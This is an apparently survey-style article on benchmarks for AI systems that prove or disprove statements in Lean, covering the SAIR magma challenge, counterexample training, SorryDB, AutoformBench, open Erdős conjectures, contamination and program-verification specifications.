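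*Less Is More* also makes two mathematical errors. It says that no complete proof procedure exists for true implications, although Birkhoff's theorem provides one, and that finite search can settle every false implication, although some have only infinite countermodels.

### Stage 2: a certificate for either answer

For Stage 2, SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, the official guide for contestants, requires a single Python program of at most 500 kilobytes. The program must return "true" or "false" with a certificate, which is Lean code that proves the answer, so guessing no longer helps. The program can call gpt-oss-120b, but the organizers fix the model and its settings.

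In the Solo track, the program starts fresh on each problem and has an hour to solve it. It can submit certificates to the judge repeatedly and use the error messages to repair them. In the Marathon track, one run covers many problems with a shared budget. The standard budget for 100 problems is 30,000 seconds, an average of five minutes each, and about 3.3 million tokens, so the program must choose which problems to spend more time on. These limits date from June 2026, when the organizers still called them provisional.

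The public practice problems come in four sets:

| Set | Problems | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Hard 1 | 69 | 24 | 45 |
| Hard 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Hard 3 | 400 | 195 | 205 |

The final evaluation used 200 other problems. Fifty were normal, fifty hard and fifty extra hard, all about laws with up to four uses of ◇. The last fifty were normal problems about laws with five uses, so they were not among the 22 million implications that the Equational Theories Project had settled.

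The judge writes the proposition to be proved and the program supplies only the proof, so the program cannot change the question. For "true", the proposition is that every magma satisfying the first law also satisfies the second; for "false", it is that some magma satisfies the first law but not the second. Although the guide describes countermodels as finite, the proposition also allows infinite ones.

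The judge restricts magmas to Lean's lowest universe level, which avoids the problem with negation and universe levels described earlier. This restriction doesn't change any answers, because the countermodel in Birkhoff's argument consists of ordinary expressions and fits at that level.

Each certificate can contain at most 100,000 characters, and Lean has five minutes to check it. Certificates for "false" have a tighter limit of 20,000 bytes, so a program can't paste in a huge table. The judge rejects placeholders such as `sorry` and axioms that aren't on its list. It reports whether a failed answer was unreadable, wrongly formatted, an incomplete proof or a proof that Lean rejected, but only accepted certificates score.

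### How Rózsa divides its time

Kissas's solver, Rózsa, solved 199 of the 200 final problems and tied for sixth place on the main Solo leaderboard. The five entries above it presumably solved all 200. Rózsa can call gpt-oss-120b as a last resort. The public record does not show whether it did so in the official run, but it solved the same 199 problems when Kissas reran it with the model switched off.

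Rózsa alternates between the two searches, starting with the cheapest methods. In simplified form, the order is:

| Step | Looking for | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Countermodel | All tables with two or three elements, and some regular tables with up to five |
| 2 | Proof | One use of the first law, or a short chain of replacements |
| 3 | Countermodel | Random tables with four or five elements, and regular ones with up to nine |
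| 4 | Proof | Completion, with several different limits |
| 5 | Countermodel | Arithmetic formulas on ten to seventeen elements |
| 6 | Proof | Longer chains of replacements |
| 7 | Countermodel | More formulas, and repair of faulty tables with four to six elements |
| 8 | Countermodel | One fixed infinite magma, then a systematic search of six-element tables |
| 9 | Proof | A final attempt to derive a projection law |

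The formulas in step 5 let a solver find countermodels that are far too large to find by trying every table. Each one defines x ◇ y on the numbers from 0 to n − 1 as the remainder of ax + by + c after division by n. With eleven elements, there are only 1,331 such formulas, while the number of possible tables has 127 digits.

The solver can also test a law on such a formula without trying every assignment. To refute the earlier claim that x ◇ x = x implies x ◇ y = y ◇ x, it can set c to 0. The first law then becomes (a + b)x = x, which holds if a + b leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. The second law holds only if a = b. With n = 5, a = 2 and b = 4, the first law holds because 6 leaves remainder 1, but the second fails because a and b differ.

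In repair, Rózsa instead starts with a completely filled table and finds an assignment that violates the first law. It then changes one of the table entries involved, preferring changes that leave fewer violations. Once the first law holds everywhere, it checks whether the second law fails somewhere.

Every search has its own time limit, and when one fails, Rózsa moves on to the next method. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (Ma, Zhang and Cázares, 2026) describes another Stage 2 solver that does the same. It solved all 1,889 problems in six public sets without calling a language model, but its developers could use those problems while building it.

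Small programming mistakes can matter as much as the choice of method. An early version of that solver failed to delete equations that had become trivial, of the form s = s, so it wasted time on variants of the first law. It ran for 810 seconds on one problem without finding a proof, but found one in 0.6 seconds after the developers fixed the bug. Another version scored 0 out of 800 because it crashed while reading problems that used an asterisk instead of ◇. After that was corrected, it solved all 800.

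In Kissas's rerun, half the problems took Rózsa less than three seconds each. It answered "true" 99 times and "false" 100 times. Of its countermodels, 29 had two elements, 45 had four and five had eleven. Half its certificates were 255 bytes or shorter, but the longest was about 40,000 bytes.

### Where the searches fail

The one problem that Rózsa missed asks whether

x = (y ◇ ((z ◇ x) ◇ z)) ◇ (y ◇ x)

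implies

x = (y ◇ z) ◇ ((x ◇ (w ◇ z)) ◇ x).

Rózsa stopped after about three minutes, with 57 minutes left, because it had reached the end of its list of methods. In the final step, it spent 25 seconds trying to prove the projection law x ◇ y = y, which would imply the second law. But the first law does not imply the projection law. For a counterexample, define x ◇ y = 1 − y on the set {0, 1}. The right side of the first law is then 1 − (y ◇ x) = 1 − (1 − x) = x, so the first law holds. The projection law fails because 0 ◇ 0 = 1.

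A solver that saved the magmas from its countermodel searches could have tested the projection law on the magma above and skipped the attempt. Rózsa tests magmas only against the original implication. The magma above satisfies both original laws, so it doesn't settle the problem itself, and neither did Kissas's later analysis.

Kissas also built two harder sets. The first has 200 true implications in which the Equational Theories Project had linked the two laws by a chain of at least fifteen known implications. Rózsa proved 197 of them without being given the chains. Its early, simple methods were enough in 58 cases, so a long chain doesn't always mean a difficult proof.

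The second set has 821 false implications. At least 819 of them have no finite countermodel, so a longer search through finite tables could not have disproved them. Rózsa solved only 147 of the 821, or 18%. All 147 solutions used the same infinite magma or its mirror image, and they covered six of the 110 different starting laws. For the other implications, this magma may not be a countermodel, or Rózsa may have failed to prove that it was one.

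To refute more of these implications, a solver needs to construct infinite magmas. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that does this for Austin laws. The only finite magmas that satisfy an Austin law have one element, but some infinite magma satisfies it too. The elements of the program's magmas are trees. Normally, a ◇ b is a new tree with a and b as its two branches. To make a law of the form x = (…) ◇ (…) hold, the program adds exceptions that return x when the two inputs have the forms inside the brackets.

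Two exceptions might give different results for the same pair of inputs, so the program must prove that this never happens. It splits the proof into cases. Each case either ends in a contradiction or leads back to the same question about smaller trees, and the trees cannot keep shrinking forever. The program then writes the magma and the whole argument as a Lean certificate.

The Equational Theories Project had left 96 laws with five uses of ◇ as possible Austin laws. Zhao and colleagues showed that 28 of them are Austin laws, a result they could not find in any earlier work. Three established automated provers, given two minutes per law, settled none of the 28. The method works only if a law has a suitable set of exceptions, so it cannot cover every infinite countermodel, but it goes well beyond testing one fixed magma.

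### Training language models to disprove

For magmas, programmers can list useful types of countermodel in advance. In general mathematics, a counterexample might be a number, a function or a geometric space, so a language model has to suggest it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from both true and false statements as early as 2024. Its developers translated informal problems into millions of Lean statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, so nobody had to establish beforehand which were true, and even a faulty translation could be used for training.

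In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to find counterexamples. They started with 321,929 proved theorems and removed one hypothesis at a time, producing about 575,000 candidate problems. For example, removing "p is not 2" from "if p is prime and p is not 2, then p is odd" leaves the false claim `odd_of_prime` from earlier.

Removing a hypothesis doesn't always make a theorem false. For instance, the condition 0 < c in `FermatPositive` was redundant. Li and colleagues first removed hypotheses that the known proof didn't use, but a different proof might not need all the remaining ones. So a candidate problem has a confirmed counterexample only after a model finds one and Lean accepts the proof.

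An 8-billion-parameter model proposed counterexamples in ordinary mathematical language, and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the Lean proofs. Li and colleagues then trained both on their own successes and repeated the process. At first the models had few successes to learn from, because a hard problem gives no reward until a model solves it completely.

To give the models more feedback, they added a smaller reward for proving that some object violates the removed hypothesis, even if the models couldn't finish the full problem. Any counterexample to the weakened theorem must violate that hypothesis, since otherwise the original theorem would apply. In the example about primes, the removed hypothesis is "p is not 2", so the only possible counterexample is 2. On 3,000 held-out problems, the models solved about 49% in a single attempt with both rewards, compared with 43% when only full solutions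 counted.

The researchers also built three test sets, one of problems from textbooks of counterexamples, one of intermediate claims from attempted proofs, and one of faulty formal versions of mathematical problems. The table shows how many problems the trained models and the best of nine other models solved in a single attempt.

| Test set | Problems | Best other model | Trained models | Increase |
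|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook counterexamples | 1,058 | 127 | 222 | 74% |
| Intermediate claims | about 3,000 | 144 | 213 | 47% |
| Faulty formal statements | about 3,000 | 111 | 174 | 56% |

With nine attempts per problem, the trained models still did best, but their lead shrank to between 25% and 34%. Their best single-attempt result was only 21%, on the textbook problems. Some problems in these sets contain errors, so the highest possible score is unknown. The other models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind today's best.

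These tests are easier than the magma challenge in one respect, because the models know they are looking for a counterexample and so don't have to decide when to stop looking for a proof. Even so, the second model often ignored the counterexample the first had proposed and tried to prove the statement some other way. Lean checks only that a counterexample exists, so if such a proof succeeded, the first model could earn a reward for a wrong counterexample.

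## Mathematical statements: exams, libraries and open conjectures

The magma challenge's organizers could balance true and false problems because the Equational Theories Project had already settled 22 million of them. Few other areas of mathematics have so many settled problems, so most designers take their statements from exams, textbooks, unfinished Lean projects or lists of open problems. The source largely determines whether anyone knows the statement is true, whether a model may have seen a proof in training, and how much supporting theory the agent has to build.

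| Source | Truth value | Public proof | Supporting theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitions and exams | Known, almost always true | In English, often also in Lean | Nearly all in Mathlib |
| Gaps in unfinished Lean projects | Believed true | Sometimes in English, rarely in Lean | In Mathlib and the project's own files |
| Advanced textbooks | Known, true | In English | Partly missing |
| Open conjectures | Unknown | None, if the problem is really open | Enough to state the problem, not always enough to solve it |

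Exam problems are the easiest to collect, but they need little beyond Mathlib and their solutions are public. FormalProofBench extends the format to graduate-level problems. An agent can rely less on what it can look up or remember when problems come from the other three sources.

### Gaps in unfinished projects

Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) built *SorryDB* from the `sorry` gaps that people leave in unfinished Lean projects. Their January 2026 snapshot has 5,663 gaps from 78 public projects. For testing they used 1,000 of them, favoring recent ones and taking at most 21 from any project. A little over half of the 1,000 come from projects that formalize a particular theorem or theory, and about a fifth from teaching materials.

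The agent has to fill one gap and leave the others alone. A checker accepts the result if the file compiles, contains exactly one fewer `sorry` than before, and has the same goals at the remaining gaps. The agent cannot import more of the library or add separate lemmas.

Some gaps are tiny. One, from a real analysis course, requires a proof that a < c. The assumptions include a ≠ c and make c the least upper bound of a set containing a, so a ≤ c and therefore a < c. Another gap, from Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem, requires someone to first prove a general fact about groups that have a notion of volume, according to a comment in the file.

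| System | Method | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tactics, no language model | One run | 8.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 independent attempts | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 independent attempts | 15.4% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 32 independent attempts | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Up to 16 rounds with error messages | 27.1% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Up to 16 rounds with error messages | 27.9% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | The same, with library search | 30.3% |
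| At least one of the systems tested | | 35.7% |

These models date from late 2025, and current ones would presumably do much better. Goedel-Prover-V2, which was trained mainly on competition problems, barely beat a fixed list of tactics.

Examples from Letson and colleagues suggest that models struggle with definitions that exist only in one project, though the paper doesn't count failures by cause. A project on Brownian motion, for example, defines a class of paths that are continuous from the right and have limits from the left. The task was to prove that if a path is in this class, so is the square of its distance from the origin. With library search, Gemini called a lemma that does not exist. Without it, Gemini worked from the project's definition and proved the two conditions directly. Library search helped on a gap about integrals in another project, where Mathlib had the right lemma.

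Nobody knows the highest possible score on SorryDB, because the benchmark is prove-only and some goals may be false intermediate steps in the source projects. Letson and colleagues suggest trying to prove the negation of each unsolved goal to estimate how many are false, but they leave this for future work. The full snapshot also includes 1,698 gaps from Formal Conjectures, many of them open problems, and all of miniF2F.

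### Theorems beyond the library

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) contains 341 theorems, chosen because Mathlib does not cover them but has some of their foundations. They come from 24 sources, mostly lecture notes and textbooks on subjects from algebraic geometry to probability. Experts with at least PhD-level training wrote the formal statements and the definitions they required. A second expert reviewed each formalization, and the researchers also did so with help from language models.

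The agent gets the formal statement, its definitions and the book's proof in English. It must translate this proof into Lean, adding whatever definitions and lemmas it needs. Of the tasks, 230 have one `sorry` to replace. The others have 2 to 59, and the agent must replace them all to get credit.

With a limit of $200 per task, GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of the 341 tasks (82%) and Claude Opus 5 solved 211 (62%). Claude Opus 4.8 solved the fewest of the nine models, with 150 (44%). Task difficulty was mostly consistent across models. All nine solved 129 tasks, none solved another 59, and Astra missed only one task that another model solved.

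Proving even a short theorem usually required many supporting definitions and lemmas. In Astra's accepted solutions, these made up 94% of the code that the proofs used. The median solution used 3 new definitions and 20 new lemmas, and the longest added 2,763 lines. One example is Bézout's theorem, which counts the points where two algebraic curves meet. Opus 5 failed to prove it in the standard harness, where it wrote 442 lines but left out the central algebra. In a different harness, it wrote 1,740 lines and completed the proof.

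Agents usually fail this way, stopping before they have built enough theory. In 1,327 of the 1,369 failed runs, the agent gave up with money left in its budget.

Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the field of mathematics than on the ability to build missing theory. Their main evidence is that the longer Astra's solution was, the fewer models solved the task (a correlation of −0.84). This correlation covers only the tasks that Astra solved. Solution length is also an indirect measure of missing theory.

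No model specialized in one field, but some fields were much harder than others. Astra solved all 25 tasks from a text on high-dimensional statistics but only 11 of 27 on elliptic curves. Mathlib may lack more of the theory that elliptic curves require, which would fit the researchers' explanation. However, their experiment does not separate the effect of missing theory from that of the field itself.

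### Open conjectures

When a task is built on an open conjecture, neither the agent nor the designer knows whether the conjecture or its negation can be proved. Formal Conjectures is the largest source of such tasks. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the collection had 7,559 statements by November 2026, of which 1,642 were open and 2,923 solved. The other 2,994 are supporting statements, such as textbook facts and small tests of the definitions. About half the open statements come from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. One problem can produce several statements, so the collection has fewer than 1,642 open problems.

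Contributors write each problem in English and in Lean, and label it by status and subject. Six Lean experts, including Buzzard, audited the first set before its release. The maintainers also use AI provers to find faulty statements, because a surprisingly easy proof or disproof often means the Lean version is wrong. They have classified 291 such errors. When someone claims to have settled an open conjecture, a person checks that the formal statement matches the original problem.

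To compare systems over time, the maintainers froze a set of 100 open statements and a set of 100 that were not open. In early runs with modest budgets, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of AlphaProof solved none of the open statements. Claude Opus 5 proved 39% of the other set without tools and 68% with them. Only half of that set is research results, and the rest is supporting material.

Larger efforts have since proved or disproved many conjectures. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which a Gemini-based agent had translated into Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 with a budget of up to $50 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random subset of 100, with up to $200 per conjecture. Models disproved roughly half of the conjectures they settled in this subset. Of the 492 conjectures, most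 had probably received little attention, and 37% came from one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used harder problems. Bloom selected 68 conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra proved one and disproved one, and the other four models settled none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra's total rose to three proofs and two disproofs.

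One of the disproofs settled a question that Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that for suitable n it can be as small a fraction as you like. The other disproof also went against what Erdős and his coauthors had expected, so an agent that trusted expert opinion about which side to prove would have failed on both.

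Failures are harder to interpret. The agent may have lacked the right idea, or it may have had a correct argument that relied on published results missing from Mathlib, which it would have had to prove first. A designer can't tell from the score which happened.

A success may also mean little if the formal statement is wrong. One conjecture in the OEIS set is that two sequences agree after a shift. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the agent proved the formal statement with a shift of zero.

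The original problem can also be faulty. Erdős Problem 728 asks whether a!·b! can divide n!·(a + b − n)! when a and b are both larger than a fixed fraction of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n. As first worded, it has a trivial answer for large n, because setting a = b = n makes both products n!·n!. The corrected version rules this out by also setting an upper limit on a + b. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem became the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature.

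### Keeping solutions out of the training data

Contamination means that a model saw the solution to a test problem in training and may be reproducing it. In formal mathematics, contamination can be partial, because a model may have read a proof in English but never in Lean. Arnal and colleagues tested how much the English proof helps by hiding the textbook from the agent. Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the book and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with it and 133 without. The researchers attribute the small differences to the models' strong knowledge of mathematics. If they are right, the ideas behind many of these proofs were in the training data, and the tasks were still hard because the agent had to rebuild the theory in Lean.

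Lean proofs can also leak into training data. The frozen set of solved statements in Formal Conjectures includes small tests whose proofs are in the public repository. The maintainers hid these proofs during the evaluation, but a model could have been trained on them. Their second set contains only research results that had no formal proof when the set was released.

The most direct defense is to keep the problems private. In First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom compare with their own, mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved but not yet published, so every problem has a solution of known difficulty. But such problems are scarce, and the second round had only ten. AI systems got at least one passing grade on seven of them. The solutions are in English, so thirty referees had to grade them. A private set of Lean statements would not need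 referees to grade the proofs, but outsiders could not check the statements for errors, and the set would lose its protection once someone published it.

SorryDB instead relies on new material. Letson and colleagues plan a snapshot every six months and record when each gap was written, so testers can exclude gaps written before a model's training cutoff. They also propose comparing each snapshot's goals with earlier ones to catch repeats. This keeps the supply of tasks large and public, but a new gap can be a step in an old theorem with a textbook proof. Success rates from different snapshots also aren't comparable, because the tasks change. As provers improve, people will use them to fill the easy gaps, leaving harder ones for the next snapshot. Letson and colleagues therefore suggest ratings like those in chess, based on which prover beats which on shared tasks.

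Open problems protect best against memorization, because no complete solution exists. A model may still have read partial results, but so has any mathematician who works on the problem. But many of these problems may be too hard for models to solve. In the systematic test of the 68 Erdős problems, four of the five models scored zero, so the benchmark could not rank those four.

Establishing that a problem is open can also be hard. Of the 100 open statements in the frozen set, the maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved. Fourteen of these were new results, but three had already been settled in the literature. An earlier project reported 13 results from 700 Erdős problems labeled open, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating this as a success rate, because the researchers found some of the 13 solutions in the literature.

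The protection ends when someone publishes a solution. Adamczewski's remedy is to remove every conjecture that was solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on what remains. This can be applied after the fact and needs no secrecy, but it shrinks the set and is likely to remove the easiest problems first.

### Where false statements come from

Almost all statements from exams and textbooks are true, and most of the false ones are there by mistake. AlphaProof found no disproofs in any of its runs on the frozen set of solved statements. Most statements in SorryDB are probably true as well, though nobody has measured the proportion.

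Open conjectures give a better mix of true and false statements. Half the solved OEIS conjectures in the smaller set were false, but the share among all 100 may differ. A false conjecture may need only one counterexample, so agents may settle false ones more often than true ones.

A designer who wants a balance of true and false statements has to add false ones. The simplest way is to negate theorems, but a disproof of "not P" is essentially a proof of P. Negated theorems therefore test whether the agent can tell true statements from false ones without requiring it to find a counterexample. If most of the statements that begin with "not" are false, the agent may also be able to guess the answer from that word.

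Another way is to replace the correct value in a theorem with a plausible wrong one. Adamczewski and Bloom do something similar with an open problem, which asks how many colors are needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so they made three tasks, one for each value. Two of the three statements must be false, and nothing in their form shows which.

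However, statements with wrong values can be too easy to refute. One of AutoformBench's sources contains a misprint that amounts to saying that the negative numbers in a list add up to the total minus the sum of the absolute values, when the correct formula is half of that. A list containing only −1 is a counterexample, because the misprinted formula gives −2. The experts corrected the misprint before release, but it would have made a trivial task if a designer had planted it on purpose.

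Refuted conjectures make better false statements because a mathematician found them plausible enough to propose. Several in the OEIS set hold for every small case. One concerns Sierpiński numbers, which are odd numbers k such that k·2ᵐ + 1 is not prime for any positive m. The conjecture says that for every n, a = 9,454,129 + 11,184,810n and a + 28 are consecutive Sierpiński numbers. An agent refuted it with n = 162,178,349,052,694, for which a + 4 is also a Sierpiński number.

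Nobody could reach that n by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on, but there is a standard way to construct Sierpiński numbers. If you choose k so that it leaves suitable remainders when divided by a few primes, then for every m, at least one of those primes divides k·2ᵐ + 1. In the agent's example, eight primes cover every m. The whole run cost about $3, so an agent with the right construction can find even an enormous counterexample cheaply. The drawback of using refuted conjectures is contamination, since the refutation becomes public along with the news that the conjecture is false.

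A designer can screen statements from any source before using them. To check for trivial yes-or-no questions in *OpenFrontiers*, a set of 200 Lean statements of solved and open problems, the developers ran automatic probes on these questions with both possible answers. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) reports that no probe proved or refuted a statement. A designer can also try to guess the truth values from surface features alone, an approach that had some success in one cheat sheet for the magma challenge. Each statement labeled false needs a checked disproof, just as when a designer removes a hypothesis from a theorem.

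## Properties of programs and other modelled systems

Programs are a natural source of false statements because many have bugs. If a program fails on some input, the claim that it is correct is false, and that input is a counterexample. To turn a program into a task, a designer uses Lean to write a model of the code, a specification of what the code should do, and a claim that the code meets the specification.

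### A small program with a bug

This function should return the largest number in a list:

```lean
def largest : List ℕ → ℕ
  | [] => 0
  | x :: xs => max x (largest xs)

def IsLargest (l : List ℕ) (m : ℕ) : Prop :=
  m ∈ l ∧ ∀ x ∈ l, x ≤ m

theorem largest_correct : ∀ l, IsLargest l (largest l) := by
  sorry
```

The model, `largest`, returns 0 for the empty list `[]`. For a list with first element `x` and remainder `xs`, it returns the larger of `x` and the result for `xs`. The specification, `IsLargest`, requires a value `m` to be in the list and no element to exceed `m`. The claimed theorem is that `largest` meets this specification for every list.

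For the list [3, 5], the function correctly returns 5. For the empty list it returns 0, which is not in the list, so the theorem is false:

```lean
theorem largest_correct.disproof :
    ¬ ∀ l, IsLargest l (largest l) := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h []).1 (by simp)
```

Here `h []` applies the claim to the failing input, and `.1` picks out the first half of the result, which is that 0 is in the empty list. The tactic `simp` proves that the empty list has no elements.

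A programmer could repair this by adding a precondition to the theorem that requires the input list to be nonempty, or by changing the function to report "no answer" for an empty list. Either repair leads to a true theorem, but Lean cannot determine which one the function's users need.

A model can also hide a bug. Starting from 0 is safe here because the elements are natural numbers. If the real program also accepts negative numbers, it wrongly returns 0 for the list [−5], and no proof about this model will reveal this error.

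### Fixed-size numbers and loops

Translating the code automatically leaves less room for such gaps. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs written in Rust. In the translation, every arithmetic operation returns either a number or a failure, so a proof of correctness also has to show that no calculation goes out of range.

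One of the programs reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer, turning 123 into 321, and returns 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. The code first handles −2,147,483,648, the smallest 32-bit integer, as a special case because the next step makes negative inputs positive, and 2,147,483,648 is one too large for a 32-bit integer. Without that special case, the correctness theorem would be false, with this number as the only counterexample among more than four billion possible inputs.

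The main part of the program is a loop that moves digits from `cur` to `res`:

| Steps done | `cur` | `res` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | 0 | 321 |

The claim that `res` is the reversed number is true only at the end, so an agent cannot prove it by stepping through the loop. The agent needs an invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and that each step preserves. Neither the code nor the specification states one, and finding an invariant is often the hardest part of proving a program correct. Claude Opus 5.5 found and used the invariant that `cur` and `res` are never negative and that moving the remaining digits of `cur` to `res` would give the right answer. When `cur` reaches 0, no digits remain, so `res` is the answer. The agent wrote the whole proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in two minutes.

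### Judging specifications

Many benchmarks supply the specification. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, also test whether an agent can write one. They adapted 161 problems from HumanEval, a well-known set of small Python exercises. The agent starts from a description in English and has to do four things:

1. Write a specification in Lean.
2. Prove that it is equivalent to a reference specification written by a person.
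3. Write the program.
4. Prove that the program meets the reference specification.

In 2025, no system completed all four for more than one problem. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with three newer agents and audited the benchmark. The table shows the results for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, which they judged the strongest of the three.

| Result | Problems | Out of |
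|---|---|---|
| Wrote a valid specification | 159 | 161 |
| Proved its specification equivalent to the reference | 67 | 161 |
| Proved a program correct against the reference | 104 | 161 |
| Completed all four tasks | 59 | 161 |
| Proved a program correct against its own valid specification | 151 | 157 |

Most of these counts combine runs with different prompts. Claude itself judged which specifications were valid, and the researchers inspected its judgments. The last row leaves out four problems with defects in parts of the file that the agent couldn't change. Two of these depend on open conjectures. In one of those two, the agent must write a program about the Collatz sequence, and proving the program correct would essentially require proving the Collatz conjecture.

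The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. Some specifications describe the wrong task. One describes finding the smallest prime in a list instead of the largest, and another describes decrypting a message instead of encrypting it. In 15 cases, the specification has "A and B" where "if A, then B" was needed. In a problem about remainders, for example, the specification requires the divisor to be positive instead of assuming that it is, so no program can meet the specification when the divisor is 0.

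Thakur and colleagues had presented one of the faulty specifications as an example of good design. The program should return "true" exactly when a list reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most w. They avoided writing it this directly, because a model could copy the condition into its program and get a trivial proof. Instead, they required that:

- if the result is true, the list reads the same in both directions;
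- if the result is true, the sum is at most w;
- if the list does not read the same in both directions, the result is false;
- if the sum exceeds w, the result is false.

A program that always returns "false" meets all four conditions, because none of them requires the result to be true. The last two conditions restate the first two.

Proving programs correct won't reliably expose such errors, since Claude proved a program correct against 34 of the faulty specifications. Comparing specifications exposes more errors, but it is a poor way to score an agent, because a correct specification can't be equivalent to a faulty reference. Even two correct specifications may differ if the English description is ambiguous. In two problems, the reference accepts the output list in any order, but Claude's version requires the input order. Sosso and colleagues found 13 problems where both versions were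 defensible but never matched. Asking Claude for several interpretations hardly helped. It wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems, and only 15 were equivalent to the reference.

The equivalence test can also accept a bad specification, such as one that repeats a mistake in the reference. It accepts two unrelated specifications if no program can meet either of them, since the theorem only requires that any program meeting one also meets the other. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. A benchmark could rule them out by also requiring a program that provably meets each specification, but this wouldn't catch a shared mistake.

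Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) also tested their specifications on examples in *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. For each problem, they generated correct outputs, which the specification should accept, and up to ten times as many wrong ones, which it should reject. This exposed 60 specifications that were too weak. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The original specification also accepted −9 and −8. Such tests don't depend on how a specification is worded, but they can miss errors that the examples don't trigger.

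### Turning tests into theorems

Programmers already write many properties of their code as property-based tests. A property-based test runs a function on many random inputs and checks that a property holds for each one. For example, it might check that a sorting function returns a sorted list. The claim that the property holds for every input is a statement to prove or disprove.

*FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) collected 54,345 property-based tests from public Python projects. Most were copies, many of them from versions of the machine-learning library PyTorch. The released collection has 7,413 distinct tests, though the project's web page (Galois, *FVSpec*) gives an earlier count of 11,039. A language model translated 2,623 of the released tests into Lean, often in several versions. These translations, and those of 149 tests that can't be traced to the current release,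 make up 9,415 Lean specifications. Half of the specifications contain six or more theorems, each of which an agent can prove or disprove.

Some translations were nonsense. When the model failed to infer a function's return type, it used `Unit`, a Lean type with only one value. A theorem that the function returns that value is then true whatever the function does. The researchers searched the text for such theorems and removed them. They also dropped files that didn't compile, often because the model had used a name that doesn't exist in Lean. A third filter removed theorems that the model had put in the file meant for the program.

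These filters don't check whether a theorem is true or still matches the test. For example, one test checks that a collection keeps all the alerts added to it. In the real program, a new alert overwrites any earlier one with the same reference, so the test generates only alerts with different references. The Lean version replaces the collection with a list that never overwrites anything. The resulting theorem is true, but it doesn't show that the real collection keeps alerts with different references.

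If the model had included the overwriting but omitted the condition on references, the theorem would have been false, and two alerts with the same reference would have been a counterexample. An agent would have received credit for the disproof, even though the error was in the translation, not the program. Someone has to run the counterexample in the original Python to find out whether a disproof reveals a real bug.

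In 41% of the specifications, Lean has only the function's name and type, not its code, so most interesting claims about the function can be neither proved nor disproved. Databases, clocks and other outside systems cause a similar problem, because the model replaces them with axioms that leave out how they work. For example, a test that a response takes less than 100 milliseconds is meaningless in such a model.

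Dougherty and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on 100 specifications that a smaller model had labeled easy and 100 that it had labeled hard. On average, the models proved or disproved 70% of the easy ones and 49% of the hard ones.

### Pairs of safe and unsafe functions

A useful specification should tell a correct program from a similar one with a flaw. Stanford's *VeriBench* has 884 tasks in which an agent translates a Python program into Lean and writes and proves theorems about it. Of these, 227 pair a vulnerable function with a safe one. In one pair, both functions copy data from a source to a destination, but only the safe one first checks that the data will fit. The reference solution includes a theorem that, with new names and slightly different notation, looks like this:

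```lean
theorem fits_if_copied (target source : List ℕ)
    (h : safeCopy target source ≠ none) :
    source.length ≤ target.length
```

Here `none` means that the function reports an error, so the theorem is that the copy succeeds only if the source is no longer than the destination. This rules out a function that always copies but not one that always reports an error, so the specification also needs a theorem that the copy succeeds when the data fits.

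Whether this theorem distinguishes the two functions depends on the Lean model. In Python, the unsafe function also stops with an error when the source is too long, but only after it has overwritten the whole destination. If the model records only whether an error occurred, the theorem holds for both functions. To show the difference, the model must also record what happened to the destination.

Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 produced files that always compiled, but their theorems covered only about 10% of the reference specifications. A language model estimated this coverage, so the figure is approximate.

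### Quantum algorithms and information

Benchmark designers can model a quantum computer in the same way. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 tasks on algorithms and 40 on information theory. In every task, the agent must prove the given statement and has no option to disprove it. The designers had to define quantum states as lists of complex numbers and operations as matrices. They also had to define measurements, communication channels and measures of information.

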